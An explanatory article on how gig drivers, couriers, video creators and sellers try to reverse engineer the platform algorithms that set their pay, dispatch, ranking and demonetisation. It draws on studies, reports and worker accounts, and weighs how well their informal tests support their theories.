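# How gig workers reverse engineer platform algorithms, and whether that counts as auditing

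## What do platform algorithms decide, and what can workers see?

Gig workers take jobs one at a time through an online platform, such as Uber for rides or DoorDash for restaurant deliveries. The platform's software chooses which jobs each worker sees and what those jobs pay, and the companies publish only some of its rules. Workers try to reverse engineer the rest by comparing notes in forums, running small experiments, pooling their pay records and, in Europe and the UK, using data protection law to demand the platform's files on them. Video creators and online sellers do something similar with the ranking systems their income depends on. Some of this looks like an algorithm audit, meaning a systematic test of an algorithm's behaviour against a stated question or standard, but whether it counts as one is an open question.

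In 2021 the International Labour Organization counted 777 digital labour platforms worldwide, 489 of them in ride-hailing and delivery, according to Human Rights Watch's *The Gig Trap* (2025), a report on seven US companies. A Pew survey from the same year found that 16 percent of US adults had done platform work at least once. It was the main source of income for about three in ten current or recent workers.

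### What the software decides

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign jobs, set pay, rate workers and dismiss them. Zhang (2024), in *Demystifying Technology for Policymaking*, credits the term to Lee and colleagues, who studied ride-hailing drivers in 2015. The Human Rights Watch report covers seven companies. Uber and Lyft carry passengers, DoorDash and Favor deliver meals, Instacart and Shipt send workers to shop for groceries, and Amazon Flex delivers parcels. The organisation interviewed 95 workers between 2021 and 2023 and read the companies' policies. Some details in the report are probably out of date, since the companies often revise their rules. Instacart changed how it assigns orders twice in 2022.

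Dispatch is the platform's choice of which worker to offer each job. It depends on distance and on the worker's record. Human Rights Watch describes a DoorDash pilot scheme that sent the best-paid deliveries first to "Platinum" couriers. To qualify, a courier needed an acceptance rate (the share of offered jobs that a worker accepts) of 70 percent, a completion rate of 95 percent, a customer rating of 4.7 and 100 deliveries in the past 30 days. Under such a scheme, turning down bad offers lowers a courier's acceptance rate, so the courier may stop receiving the best-paid deliveries.

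Customer ratings can do the same. Shipt averages a shopper's last fifty ratings and offers the best-paying orders to the shoppers with the highest averages. Elizabeth S., a shopper in Michigan, told Human Rights Watch that she got far fewer offers after two customers gave her four stars out of five. She made less than $150 on a Sunday, when she typically made $200. She may well be right that the ratings were the cause, but an ordinary slow Sunday would have looked the same on her phone.

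Platforms also use software in removing workers, which they call deactivation. Of 127 Texas workers who answered a Human Rights Watch survey, 40 said that a platform had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those said that the company later cleared them. The respondents were volunteers, so the proportions can't be generalized to all gig workers. Shipt emailed one shopper in Austin that more than 10 percent of her deliveries were late, but her screenshots showed one late delivery in over sixty. Amazon, however, told Human Rights Watch that a human always takes part in ending a Flex driver's account. Uber (2026), in its privacy notice for drivers, promises manual review of documents that its systems flag as fraudulent, and a right of appeal.

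For video creators, the counterpart of dispatch is recommendation. *Middle-Aged Video Consumers' Beliefs About Algorithmic Recommendations on YouTube* (Alvarado, Heuer and colleagues, 2020) attributes 70 percent of viewing on the site to its recommendations. It also summarises what YouTube had disclosed about the system, which draws on titles, thumbnails and descriptions, on how long people watch, on likes, dislikes and comments, and on what similar viewers have watched. YouTube did not disclose how these factors are weighted. Creators earn a share of advertising income, and the platform can limit or remove that income for a given video, which is called demonetisation. Sellers on online marketplaces, unlike drivers, usually set their own prices, but software determines where their listings appear in search results, and buyers are unlikely to see a listing on the tenth page.

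### One ride, from tap to payment

In a US city where Uber shows drivers a fare in advance, a passenger types in a destination and sees a price before requesting a ride. At this point, no driver can see the destination or the price. Uber tells riders that it estimates the price from traffic, tolls, past data and surge pricing, a temporary multiplier on fares where demand exceeds the supply of drivers.

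When a passenger requests a ride, Uber's matching software compares nearby drivers. Uber lists location, proximity, the requested destination, traffic and "historical data" among the factors. An earlier version of its privacy notice, quoted by Human Rights Watch, also listed a driver's likelihood of accepting the trip, based on past behaviour. The matching section of the August 2026 version doesn't mention this factor, but its list is open-ended, so Uber may still use it. Only Uber can see which drivers the software compared and why it ranked one of them first.

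When Uber sends a trip request to one driver, it shows the estimated fare and the pickup and drop-off locations, according to Uber's *More transparency with Upfront Fares* (2025). The driver often has only a few seconds to accept or decline. The request does not show what the passenger will pay or what Uber would have offered another driver for the same trip. The driver's answer counts toward their acceptance rate.

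Once the driver accepts, the passenger can see the driver's first name, photograph, vehicle, rating and total number of trips, and the car's live location on a map. Uber collects much more, including the driver's precise location and phone signals that indicate harsh braking, speeding or handling the phone while driving.

After the trip, the driver's receipt shows the fare accepted at the start and, if the final amount differs, the reason. Accounts conflict on whether the driver ever learns the passenger's price. Zhang writes that drivers do not, but The Markup's *Secretive Algorithm Will Now Determine Uber Driver Pay in Many Cities* (2022) reproduced trip screens from a driver in Columbus, Ohio, which showed $14.55 for him and $13.49 for Uber. The take rate, the share of the customer's payment that the platform keeps, was therefore about 48 percent if nobody else took a cut. *Not Even Nice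 Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the UK the driver's app does not show the passenger's price and Uber forbids drivers to ask passengers for it. Since December 2024 drivers there have seen a weekly average take rate, with no breakdown by trip. Because the receipt arrives after the trip, even one that shows the full split cannot help a driver decide whether to take that job.

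### From a rate card to an offer

Drivers used to be able to check their pay with a pencil. Leaving tolls and extras aside, the rule was roughly

driver's pay = (1 − commission) × surge × (base + rate per mile × miles + rate per minute × minutes)

and Uber published the rates. The commission in the US was a constant 25 percent in Zhang's account; in the UK, Binns and colleagues report, it began at 20 percent and later rose to 25. With invented rates of $1 base, $1 a mile and 20 cents a minute, a ten-mile, twenty-minute trip without surge costs the passenger $15 and pays the driver $11.25. If the app showed $10, something had gone wrong, and the driver could prove it with an odometer and a clock.

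Uber changed how it priced rides for passengers first. By October 2016 it was quoting riders a price in advance while still paying drivers by the mile and minute, a spokesman told Fortune (2016). *Uber's New Fare System Raises Its Cut While Angering Drivers* (Morris, 2017) reports that in May 2017 Uber acknowledged in an email to drivers that the new system might leave them a smaller portion of some fares. By then the system covered 14 major markets. In *Upcoming changes to the Driver app*, Uber defended the change by saying that drivers' rates had not moved and that its fee was now whatever the rider paid minus whatever the driver earned. That was a fair point about drivers' pay, which anyone could still work out, but Uber's cut could no longer be calculated from it.

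Platforms also adopted dynamic pay for drivers, in which an undisclosed model sets pay for each trip instead of a published rate per mile and minute. Uber says its version, Upfront Fares, began in a few US cities in 2021, and it planned a wider expansion in 2025. Lyft began a similar scheme in 2022, and Uber brought dynamic pricing to London in early 2023. Uber's 2026 privacy notice still describes cities that pay by the minute and mile. Uber says that time to the pickup, time to the destination and demand at the destination can affect the fare, and that it no longer posts time and distance rates because drivers see the fare on every request.

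Under dynamic pay, a $10 offer for the ten-mile trip can't be a mistake, because there is no published figure to compare it with. The driver can't measure demand at the destination, and Uber doesn't say how much demand affects pay, so almost any amount is consistent with the stated rule. The driver can check only whether the receipt matches the offer. Drivers can still estimate counterfactual pay, which is what the same job would have paid under another rule. The Columbus driver used a rule of thumb of about $1 a mile, by which a 20.9-mile trip should have earned him about $21. This kind of calculation can show that a trip pays less than it once did, but not how the platform arrived at the new amount.

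Uber says the change made its system more transparent, and in one respect it did. Drivers now see more about each trip before accepting it, whereas under the old system they often didn't know the destination. But they can no longer see the rule behind each offer. Human Rights Watch's *US Major Companies Violate Gig Workers Rights* (2025) claims that workers don't know their pay until the job is over, which doesn't fit a system that shows the fare on the request, although tips and waiting fees do come later. Whether drivers also lost money is a separate question, but Binns and colleagues found that UK drivers' hourly pay fell in the following year.

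Delivery work has changed in the same way. Before 2021, Shipt paid $5 an order plus 7.5 percent of the bill, so a $100 order paid $12.50. It now bases pay on an estimate of effort that accounts for the size of the store, the driving time and the likelihood of substitutions. DoorDash bases its pay per order partly on the order's "desirability", and declined to tell Human Rights Watch how it measures this. Its couriers can choose a fixed hourly rate instead, but the rate covers only the time between accepting an order and dropping it off, and couriers who choose it may decline only one offer an hour. Amazon Flex is the exception among the seven, with a flat rate of $18 to $25 an hour depending on location.

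### The case for secrecy, and the complaint

In October 2022, Human Rights Watch asked Uber and Lyft which factors they use to calculate pay, and both declined to share them. Platforms usually justify such refusals by citing trade secrecy, because a rival could copy a good pricing model or undercut it. They also cite customers' privacy, since a trip record shows where and when a particular person travelled. Their other concern is manipulation, since drivers who knew exactly what triggers a surge could log off together to cause one.

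These arguments justify different amounts of secrecy. Privacy is a good reason to keep a passenger's name and address out of a driver's pay file, but a poor reason to withhold a rate per mile. The manipulation argument is strong for fraud detection, because cheats could stay just within a published threshold. It looks weaker for basic pay, since Uber operated for years with posted rates. The trade secrecy argument is the hardest to assess, because an outsider would have to see the model to judge whether it needs protecting.

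Workers object that the companies treat them as independent businesses but withhold what a business would need to know. "Why is this info kept in such a vault for an independent contractor?" asked Jacob F., a former shopper and courier whom Human Rights Watch interviewed. Workers also complain that budgeting is difficult. Mary A., who shops for Instacart, usually works ten to twelve hours to reach $100 a day, but in some weeks she averages $70 for the same hours. The Texas survey put median earnings at $5.12 an hour after subtracting work expenses and the cost of benefits that an employer would normally fund. That figure comes from self-reports by a small, unrepresentative group, but a wrong guess about which jobs to take is costly for anyone earning close to that amount.

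### What a theory of the algorithm can do

Workers have a folk theory in place of the rule. A folk theory is a person's informal causal explanation of how a system works, and it guides how they use the system. *The Algorithm and the User* (DeVito, Hancock and colleagues, 2018) lists four definitions of the term, which agree that the explanation is informal but differ on, among other things, how causal it must be.

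The most useful example comes from home heating. In *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, Kempton (1986) interviewed Michigan residents about their thermostats and found that some treated the dial like a tap, believing that turning it further made the heat come faster. From several small studies, he guessed that a quarter to a half of Americans believed something of the kind. They were wrong about the mechanism, because the furnace runs at one speed and the thermostat switches it on and off. But the tap theory correctly predicts that higher settings burn more fuel. It also leads people who come in from the cold to turn the dial up high for a while. This does make them comfortable sooner, because their clothes and the walls are still cold when the air reaches its normal temperature. One husband understood how the thermostat worked but wrongly concluded that turning the heat down at night saved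 no fuel.

A theory about an algorithm can predict what the system will do, identify the rule it follows or guide useful action, and it can do any one of these without the others. For example, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) found in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* that most people could guess which posts a large language model would label as political without knowing anything about its inner workings. They add that researchers studying folk theories have mostly asked what the theories reveal about users, and seldom whether the theories are correct.

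Since 2016, drivers have reported heading for a surge area on the map and finding on arrival that the surge has gone. Luis P., an Uber driver in Houston, told Human Rights Watch that the map entices drivers to places where there is no surge, and called the company's people "puppet masters". The surge may instead have been real and ended because enough drivers turned up. Either way the trip is likely to be wasted, so a driver who only wants to earn more that evening can sensibly stay put without knowing which explanation is right. A driver who wants to accuse Uber of deception does need to know, and vanished surges can't settle the question, however many there are, because both explanations predict them. It would help to know how many other drivers headed for the same spot, but Uber has that information and the driver doesn't.

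## How do drivers and couriers work out how jobs and pay are assigned?

Drivers who can't work something out alone usually ask other drivers in a forum or chat group. Their questions tend to be about something odd, such as a request that makes no sense, and the replies often contradict each other. Many of the explanations are never tested, but some drivers try one out on the road, and a tip that seems to work spreads as a rule of thumb.

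### A request from across town

In *Working with Machines*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2015) describe one such puzzle in detail. They interviewed 21 Uber and Lyft drivers across 13 US cities. Nineteen drove part time, and on average the drivers had been driving for about five months. The researchers also interviewed 12 passengers to check what the drivers said about passengers, and read 128 posts from driver forums and 132 blog posts and other documents from the two companies.

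The companies told drivers that the closest car gets the request. One driver, who liked to watch where other cars were, saw three in one part of town and then got a request to go there from more than ten minutes away. Either all three drivers had turned down a nearby ride, which seemed very unlikely, or the system had got the GPS wrong. The driver decided it was an error and rejected the request.

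It may not have been an error. Lee and colleagues report that dispatch depended mainly on distance, but also on the ratings that drivers and passengers had given each other and on how long a driver had been logged in. The driver reasoned well from the incomplete rule the company had provided. Another driver accepted pickups up to 17 miles away without complaint, assuming that hardly any other drivers were out.

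One Lyft driver understood that the longer he waited online, the wider the area from which Lyft would send him requests, so he switched the app off and on at traffic lights to keep the area small. Lee and colleagues treat this as real knowledge of the system, which Lyft had not made available to all drivers. Lyft drivers who lacked it thought distant requests were errors, or that drivers with higher ratings had priority. Those who blamed errors would reject the requests, which lowered their acceptance rate. A driver who blamed ratings might start handing out bottled water to raise their rating.

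A driver would have trouble finding out which explanation was right. Recording the wait and the distance for each request wouldn't be enough, because where passengers are scarce, waits are long and the next passenger is likely to be far away, whatever the software does with waiting time. The driver could get around this by tossing a coin after every five minutes of waiting and restarting the app only on heads. Quiet and busy spells would then be about equally common with and without a restart, but this would be hard to do while driving in traffic.

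### What forums are good at

All the drivers Lee and colleagues interviewed named online forums as a main source of knowledge. The forums seemed to help drivers raise their ratings. A new driver with a rating of 4.63 after 38 rides asked how to improve it and got about 50 comments within two hours, including advice to take many short downtown rides during the day. Drivers who asked such questions often came back to say that the advice had worked. Some of them would probably have improved anyway, because drivers ask for help when their rating is unusually low, and an average over 38 rides can recover by luck alone. Experienced drivers made the same point when they told her that the rating would stabilise.

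When a driver complained about a dispatch request from the far side of the city, with closer cars visible on the map, one commenter joked that he should have logged in to save the driver the trip. Others agreed that "it sucks when it happens", but nobody explained why it had happened. Threads about surge pricing were much the same, with drivers joking about surge areas that extended into a lake.

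The difference is probably due to what drivers can see. They can watch their ratings change on the screen, but they can't see the list of cars that the software compared. *Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries* (Rosenblat and Stark, 2016), a nine-month study of Uber drivers, concluded that this information gap is fundamental to the company's control over them. If this is right, drivers can't close the gap just by sharing what they notice, because some of the missing information never appears on anyone's phone.

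Drivers still end up with rules. Chan and Humphreys (2018), in *Mediatization of Social Space and the Case of Uber Drivers*, read the most-viewed post about ratings and the moderator's advice to beginners on UberPeople, a forum with about 110,000 members at the time. Members told each other to refuse any pickup more than eight minutes away, because passengers who wait long give low ratings. They also advised refusing passengers rated below 4.7, who supposedly caused trouble and tipped poorly. Another rule was to ignore surges, because they last only minutes. Some thought Uber created "fake surges".

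These rules are sensible precautions, but drivers who follow them miss the evidence that could correct them. A driver who never accepts a pickup nine minutes away won't find out how those passengers would have rated the trip. The eight-minute rule also lets drivers reject distant requests without anyone having to explain why they were sent. Chan and Humphreys argue that such practices mostly comply with Uber's system, since drivers who complain that star ratings are unfair use the same stars to judge passengers.

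Public forums may not hold the best tips. A former Uber driver interviewed for *How Platform Workers Contest Algorithmic Management* noticed that some forum members were still making good money after fares fell, but they wouldn't say how because they believed company staff were reading. He had to join private groups to find out. The same study collected about 980,000 UberPeople posts from 2015 to 2021. The researchers removed duplicates and short replies, then kept posts that contained both a word about the platform's management, such as "surge", and a word about getting around it, such as "reverse engineer", which left 21,047. The keyword filter is crude, but the result suggests that working around the software is a small part of what drivers talk about.

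In *Rideshare Transparency*, Rao, Dalal and colleagues (2025) tried to measure what drivers complain about. They collected 65,377 posts and about 1.39 million comments written between 2019 and 2022 on Reddit's Uber and Lyft driver forums. They then used GPT-4 Turbo, a large language model from OpenAI, to find concerns about the platforms' algorithms and sort them by theme. They counted 31,340 concerns about missing or misleading information. Of these, about 37 percent were about promotions, 29 percent about fares and 23 percent about how the platforms allocate rides.

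The counts are rough. Two researchers checked the first step by hand on a sample of 125 posts and 2,511 comments. The model found 78 percent of the concerns they found, but they had identified only 55 percent of the concerns it listed. Rao and colleagues argue that the later sorting steps, which agreed with human labels 74 and 82 percent of the time, removed many of the false ones. Even so, these are counts of complaints, and one driver can post many times. The order of the topics is probably more reliable than the totals.

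The quotations show better than the counts how many theories circulate at once. One driver wrote that a high acceptance rate and good ratings bring better-paid rides. Another believed that logging off to work for a rival app puts a driver at the bottom of the queue. Someone else had read that Lyft tries to pair drivers and passengers who once gave each other five stars. Any of these theories could be true or false.

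### Trials on the road

Drivers test some of these ideas, mostly with whatever they have in the car. The usual tests differ considerably in what they hold constant.

| Trial | What the worker changes | What stays about the same | What else could explain the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declining jobs to see whether offers improve | Which offers they accept | Account, app, area | Demand changes as the shift goes on, and the worker's acceptance rate falls |
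| Moving to another spot | Location | Account, app, vehicle | Time passes on the way, and the new spot has different passengers and rival drivers |
| Restarting the app | Time continuously online | Account, location | A nearby request might have come anyway, or a restart might affect the worker's place in a queue |
| Running two apps | Platform | Driver, vehicle, place, time | Each app has its own customers and its own record of the driver |
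| Comparing phones side by side | Account | Place, time | The two offers may be for different trips, and the drivers have different histories |

Drivers' most popular experiment is moving to another area, but it is also one of the weakest. One of the nine drivers whom Rao and colleagues interviewed would switch the app off when offers were poor, drive about ten miles and switch it on again. If the offers improve, the driver learns that moving was worth it that evening, but little about why, because the time has changed as well as the place. Another driver would go offline and head for a $19 surge, expecting it to drop to about $8 by the time they arrived.

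In the study by Lee and colleagues, some drivers who wanted a break without losing an hourly bonus stayed online and parked between other drivers' cars, so that requests would go to someone else. This is quite a good test of the closest-car rule, because the rule clearly predicts that these drivers will get no requests, and most other theories don't. The result can still mislead them, because they may also get no requests when the afternoon is slow.

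Drivers can avoid the problem with time by comparing phones. One driver told Rao and colleagues about two drivers' phones that showed different pay for trips of the same distance. The driver thought, "That can't be right," and suspected that Uber tailors pay to the individual. But trips of the same distance can differ in other ways that affect the fare, such as the time to the pickup. To test the suspicion, the drivers would need the same passenger's request to reach both phones, which they have no way to arrange.

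Another interviewee supplied screenshots showing higher driver pay and passenger prices for pickups east of New Jersey's Garden State Parkway than for pickups west of it. Rao and colleagues present this as evidence of algorithmic wage discrimination, meaning different pay for similar work. The screenshots are good evidence that pay and prices depend on where a trip starts, but they don't show that either depends on who is driving, because they compare places rather than drivers.

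One Reddit user came closer to a controlled trial by checking prices as a passenger. Two separate rides, one out and one back, cost $17, while the same journey booked as one ride with a stop cost $13. The route was identical and the quotes were presumably minutes apart, so the price difference most likely came from how the trip was booked. The quotes don't support the user's conclusion that drivers earn less on rides with stops, because Uber no longer pays drivers a fixed share of the passenger's price.

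Trials work best when the result is yes or no. Uber drivers can set a destination filter to request trips heading toward a place they choose, but only twice a day. A member of UberPeople worked out that a use counts only if the driver reaches the destination with the filter still on. The member avoided the limit by turning the filter off and going offline a few minutes before arrival, and reported using it "many times every day". If the theory were wrong, a driver who tried this would be unable to set the filter a third time. Anyone who read the post could check it the same evening, but nobody can check a theory about who gets the best rides that quickly.

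### #DeclineNow

#DeclineNow, a campaign that DoorDash couriers started on Facebook in 2019, asked its members to refuse any order paying less than about $7. Its organizers reasoned that DoorDash raises the pay on an order that couriers keep refusing. A single refusal would achieve little, because the next courier would take the order at the low price, so the campaign needed many couriers to refuse together.

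The theory is plausible because DoorDash's pay depends partly on an order's "desirability", and an order that ten couriers have refused is presumably not very desirable. But the company's pilot scheme for Platinum couriers discouraged refusals, because it required an acceptance rate that a courier following the campaign would probably have missed.

Couriers' own earnings are poor evidence of whether refusing low offers together raises pay. Suppose a courier gets four offers in two hours, for $3, $5, $8 and $10. Accepting all four brings in $26, or $6.50 an order. Refusing the two below $7 raises the average to $9 an order, even if DoorDash changes nothing, but the total falls to $18. The courier comes out ahead only if better offers fill the free time or the refused orders come back at a higher price. A proper test would follow the refused orders and compare towns where many couriers had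 joined with similar towns where few had. DoorDash has the records to do this. Without them, a member's higher earnings per order may only reflect the low offers they refused.

### What workers can try in different countries

A campaign like #DeclineNow only makes sense where couriers can refuse orders. *A Mixed-Methods Analysis of the Algorithm-Mediated Labor of Online Food Deliverers* (Chen, Lan and colleagues, 2022) is a study of couriers in Beijing on one of China's two big delivery platforms, based on interviews with 15 couriers and the records of 100,000. The platform has two kinds of courier, "crowdsourced" and "specialized", and only the crowdsourced ones can refuse an order. However, each courier can offer up to three orders a day to colleagues on a public board. If nobody takes an order within three minutes, it returns to the courier who offered it.

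The couriers' main theory was that the system gives an order to whoever is near the restaurant. One courier therefore stayed in an area packed with restaurants. Another, after delivering to a bad location at a busy hour, would go offline, hurry back and log on again to avoid getting another bad order on the way. This resembles the Lyft driver's trick at the traffic lights, but the courier gives up more by missing part of the busiest time of day.

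Couriers seem to have had better evidence for their theories about deadlines. They said the system allowed about half an hour extra in rain or snow, and more time when they were carrying seven or eight orders. Every order shows a deadline, so a courier can check the theory about weather each time it rains. They were also content with the rule, which one called reasonable, so not every attempt to understand a platform starts with a grievance.

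The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, summarising an article in the magazine Rest of World, describes how couriers for Zomato, an Indian delivery company, responded when it widened its delivery radius from 10 to 40 kilometres. Orders took couriers further and further from their home areas, and refusing orders hurt their ratings. Some switched off their GPS to avoid distant orders, but they earned nothing while it was off. Protests in Bengaluru led Zomato to reverse the change, but only for couriers with more than three years on the platform.

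Drivers sometimes find out about a job by asking the passenger. *Not knowing as pedagogy*, a 2019 CASTAC essay, reports that ride-hailing drivers in Delhi saw only a name and a pickup point before a trip. After accepting, many phoned the passenger to learn the destination and sometimes to agree on a more convenient drop-off. The passenger had also seen the fare, so drivers tried to gauge it in conversation.

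Yudiani, Naseem and Dillahunt (2026), in *Algorithmic and Gender-Specific Challenges of Gig Work in the Indonesian Ride-Hailing Industry*, interviewed 16 women drivers in Jakarta, whose passengers often cancelled when they learned that the driver was a woman. The drivers believed that cancellations reduced their future orders, and that it hurt them more to cancel a trip themselves than to have the passenger cancel. So a driver who felt unsafe about a long trip at night would apologise and ask the passenger to cancel, ideally without choosing "the driver asks to cancel the trip" as the reason.

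One of their theories, that consistent hours bring more rides, came from the company. Most participants said platform staff had told them this repeatedly at local meetings. A mother who believed it went online and completed a few trips even when her child was sick. The staff may have been right, but the platform also gains from having drivers online every day, and a driver who never takes a day off can't find out how it would affect her rides.

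All 16 women belonged to driver communities, mostly WhatsApp groups, some of which had a physical base near a station. Yudiani and colleagues contrast this with earlier US research, in which women avoided driver groups that men dominated. The contrast is only suggestive, because a recruitment agency found the participants through other participants and at places where drivers rest between trips, so the sample probably missed women who drive alone and know no other drivers. Besides swapping theories, members used the groups to stay safe. One driver, taking three men to a remote place at night, kept a silent group call open until she had dropped them off.

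1619 Education's *Gig Workers in India Are Uniting To Take Back Control From Algorithms* describes Santosh Kumar, an Uber driver in Hyderabad who wanted a last ride toward home near the end of a shift of almost twelve hours. When the app showed that destinations in that area weren't available, he took the problem to a Telegram group of more than 5,000 drivers.

*Global capital in local context* (Starcevic, 2025), based on interviews with 53 couriers in Croatia and Serbia, found that they responded to platforms individually, and that public protests and lawsuits were rare. Starcevic attributes this to algorithmic control, weak institutions and a system in which couriers work through subcontractors. Couriers' circumstances can also differ within one city. *From Resistance to Imbrication*, based on the researcher's seven months delivering food in Milan in 2020, found that some groups of couriers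 were much better placed than others to deal with the software.

### Drivers who stop asking

Some workers decide it isn't worth trying to work out the rules. In Delhi, new drivers struggled with how little they knew, while experienced drivers had come to accept this as part of the job. The experienced drivers could repeat theories when asked, for instance that five-star drivers get five-star passengers, but they didn't plan around them. Nearly all aimed to earn 1,500 to 2,000 rupees a day (about $20 to $25) to break even, whether that took ten trips or fifteen. A daily target works under any dispatch rule, which helps when the company keeps changing the rules by text message, but it also means working longer hours when pay falls.

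One American driver told Lee and colleagues that he mostly ignored the surge map because he had lived in the city for 35 years. His knowledge of where passengers would be may have been more accurate than the map, and the next update would not make it outdated. Another driver, in a study by Rao and colleagues, had set the app to accept every ride automatically. This protected his acceptance rate and let him watch the road, but it also meant taking some very badly paid trips.

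Giving up in this way can be sensible, but it can also be a sign of exhaustion. *How Platform Workers Contest Algorithmic Management* summarises a 2025 study by Weber and colleagues of how food couriers cope with software they find threatening. Some couriers worked out its behaviour together or used technical skill to manipulate it, while others denied the problem, disengaged or complied more than they needed to. Those who acted early became more resilient, and those who only reacted were more likely to end up exhausted and to withdraw. It isn't obvious which caused which, since an exhausted courier has little energy left to experiment.

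The former Uber driver who had to join private groups learned there to position himself where a surge was about to start and to switch on the app only when it did. This earned him a decent income for a while, then stopped working. He thought Uber had changed the system to stop this, and it may well have, though he had no way to check. He looked for another method, didn't find one, and quit in 2021 after six years of full-time driving. The researchers collected 275 release notes for Uber's driver app from October 2016 to September 2023, more than three a month. Many of those updates probably had nothing to do with dispatch or pay, but a driver can't easily tell which ones did, so the results of even a careful trial may be out of date.

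## How do creators and sellers test ranking and monetisation systems?

YouTube creators can test whether a video suits advertisers before they publish it, then change one detail and test it again. Uber drivers can't repeat an offer in this way. The creator uploads the video as unlisted, which hides it from the public but lets YouTube's software check it. *Paying Attention to the Algorithm Behind the Curtain* (Dunna, Keith and colleagues, 2022) reports that the first decision takes 20 to 60 minutes. If a yellow dollar icon appears, YouTube has demonetised the video, and the creator can change a word in the title and try again. Nobody has watched the video yet, so a failed trial does little harm. Beginners can't do this, because a channel needed at least 1,000 subscribers and 4,000 hours of viewing in the past year to earn any advertising income.

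Ranking is harder to test. A creator who wants to know which videos YouTube recommends has to publish one and wait for views, but the views also depend on the subject, the day and whatever else came out that week. Publishing two versions doesn't help much, because they compete for the same viewers.

A marketplace seller can rewrite a listing's title in a minute and then look for it in the search results. If she sells forty similar mugs, she could toss a coin for each one, add the word "gift" to its title if the coin lands heads, and compare how far the two groups have moved in the results a week later. Tossing a coin keeps her from rewriting only the listings that are doing badly. A host who rents out a single flat has no second listing to compare it with. If she lowers her price and gets more bookings, the platform may have ranked her higher, or guests may have liked the price. Her position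 in the search results would be better evidence of a ranking change than her bookings, although it can also change because a neighbour has raised his price.

### Fifteen thousand titles

Some creators had long suspected that YouTube demonetised videos with words such as "gay" in the title. In the summer of 2019, three people tested this. Een ran Nerd City, a commentary channel with 700,000 subscribers, Andrew ran the channel YouTube Analyzed, and Sealow headed a research firm. According to The Verge's *YouTube moderation bots punish videos tagged as ‘gay’ or ‘lesbian,’ study finds* (2019), Andrew tested about 15,300 words by hand in June and early July, drawing on Webster's Dictionary, Urban Dictionary and Google search results. Sealow then ran a second, automated round of 14,000 words, which took about two weeks.

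They uploaded a separate unlisted video for each word, using the word as the title. Each video was one or two seconds long and had no pictures or sound that could put off an advertiser. After about two hours, they recorded whether YouTube had demonetised it. The videos differed only in their titles, so if "gay" was demonetised and "happy" wasn't, the word was the likely cause. Tubefilter's *Nerd City Calls On YouTube For More Demonetization Transparency Amid New Study* adds that they used a single unnamed channel with no earlier demonetisation problems.

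"Gay" failed consistently, while "straight" and "heterosexual" passed. "Lesbian", "bisexual" and "queer" usually passed, but not on every run. "Abortion" always failed, but the plural always passed. "Bold" and "Colorado" failed, while some homophobic slurs passed.

Testing this many words is likely to produce some odd results. If the software wrongly demonetised one harmless upload in a hundred at random, testing 15,296 words once would produce about 153 false flags. Repeating the tests would clear most of these, but it wouldn't reveal the error if the software wrongly flagged "Colorado" every time.

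Kingsley, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Give everybody [..] a little bit more equity*, reviewed the testers' spreadsheet and report but did not rerun the test. They put the number of demonetising words at about 900, roughly 6 percent of the total. These included 51 words related to gender, 33 to disability, 17 to sexual orientation and 16 to race. The counts are hard to interpret without knowing how many words of each kind the testers tried. If they tried 500 words about disability, 33 demonetising words would be close to the overall rate. The flagged words also included "audit", "bias" and "evidence", but their presence may be no more meaningful than that of "Colorado".

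The testers' stronger evidence came from whole titles. They took 100 titles containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and YouTube demonetised 33 of them. When they replaced those words with "happy" or "friend", all 33 passed. This is very unlikely to be luck. If every upload had a 33% chance of failing regardless of its title, the chance of all 33 passing the second time would be 0.67^33, or about 1 in 550,000. A stricter test would also re-upload the original titles to confirm that they still failed, and swap an unrelated word, such as "Hollywood", to see whether any change of wording has the same effect.

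Accounts differ on where the titles came from. Kingsley and colleagues report that the testers took them from the top search results and checked that the original videos complied with YouTube's rules, whereas Tubefilter says they were made up. The examples that Lothian-McLean (2019) quotes in *YouTube comes under criticism for 'demonetising queer content'*, such as "Top 10 Lesbian Couples in Hollywood Who Got Married", look like ordinary YouTube titles. Either way, 67 of the 100 titles kept their advertising, so an LGBTQ-related word was not enough on its own to get a video demonetised.

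### A score or a list?

Sealow proposed that YouTube's software scores each video from 0 to 1 for how likely a human reviewer would be to demonetise it, then demonetises every video above a threshold, for which he gave 0.35 as an example. If an empty video called "gay" scored 0.45 and one called "lesbian" scored about 0.35, the software would always demonetise the first, but small changes in the system would determine whether it demonetised the second. This would explain the mixed results, which a simple list of banned words would not.

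It would also explain how the bias arose without anyone intending it. Sealow pointed out that human reviewers had demonetised some LGBTQ creators for talking about sex and anti-LGBTQ videos for hate speech. Software that learned from those decisions would treat the words themselves as a bad sign. The testers also suggested that videos about mass shootings of LGBTQ people had skewed the data, but they didn't test this. Checking either idea would require the decisions that YouTube used to train the software.

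The empty videos isolate the title, which is the test's main strength. But if Sealow was right about the score, this is also its main weakness, because the software has hardly anything else to score. A ten-minute cookery video with "lesbian" in the title might score 0.1, because the rest of it is harmless. The test is therefore good evidence that certain words counted against a video in 2019, but poor evidence of how many real videos lost income because of them. Boing Boing's *YouTube demonetizing videos where LGBTQ keywords are said* (2019) quotes the testers' warning that nobody should read the spreadsheet as a list of banned words.

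YouTube told reporters that it had no list of LGBTQ-related words that trigger demonetisation. It said that it used machine learning, that its systems sometimes got things wrong, and that successful appeals helped to correct them. This is compatible with what the testers found, because software can penalise a word that nobody put on a list.

The company also said that before introducing new monetisation software, it compared videos from LGBTQ creators with videos from the whole site and made sure there was no bias. That check is sensible, but it could miss a penalty on videos about gay life. A gay creator who reviews kitchen equipment would probably avoid the penalty, and enough creators like that would hide it. Several LGBTQ creators told Kingsley and colleagues that they had escaped demonetisation because they didn't make LGBTQ content.

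Google did keep a word list in a neighbouring system, the Google Ads website, where advertisers enter search terms to find YouTube videos to advertise on. The Markup's *How We Discovered Google’s Social Justice Blocklist for YouTube Ad Placements* (2021) describes how reporters ran 62 terms related to racial and social justice through the site's underlying interface. The interface responded differently to blocked terms than to terms with no matching videos, so the reporters could identify which were blocked. Google had blocked 17 of the terms outright, including "Black Lives Matter", but not "White lives matter". Deleting the spaces got 13 of the 17 past the block, which is consistent with a crude text filter.

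Google confirmed that it used blocklists there and didn't dispute the analysis. It then blocked 32 more of the terms, but returned the response that normally means "no videos found", so nobody could repeat the test in the same way. The finding isn't direct evidence about demonetisation, which is a separate system, but it makes the creators' suspicion of a word list more plausible. It also shows that a system is much easier to test when its responses are unambiguous.

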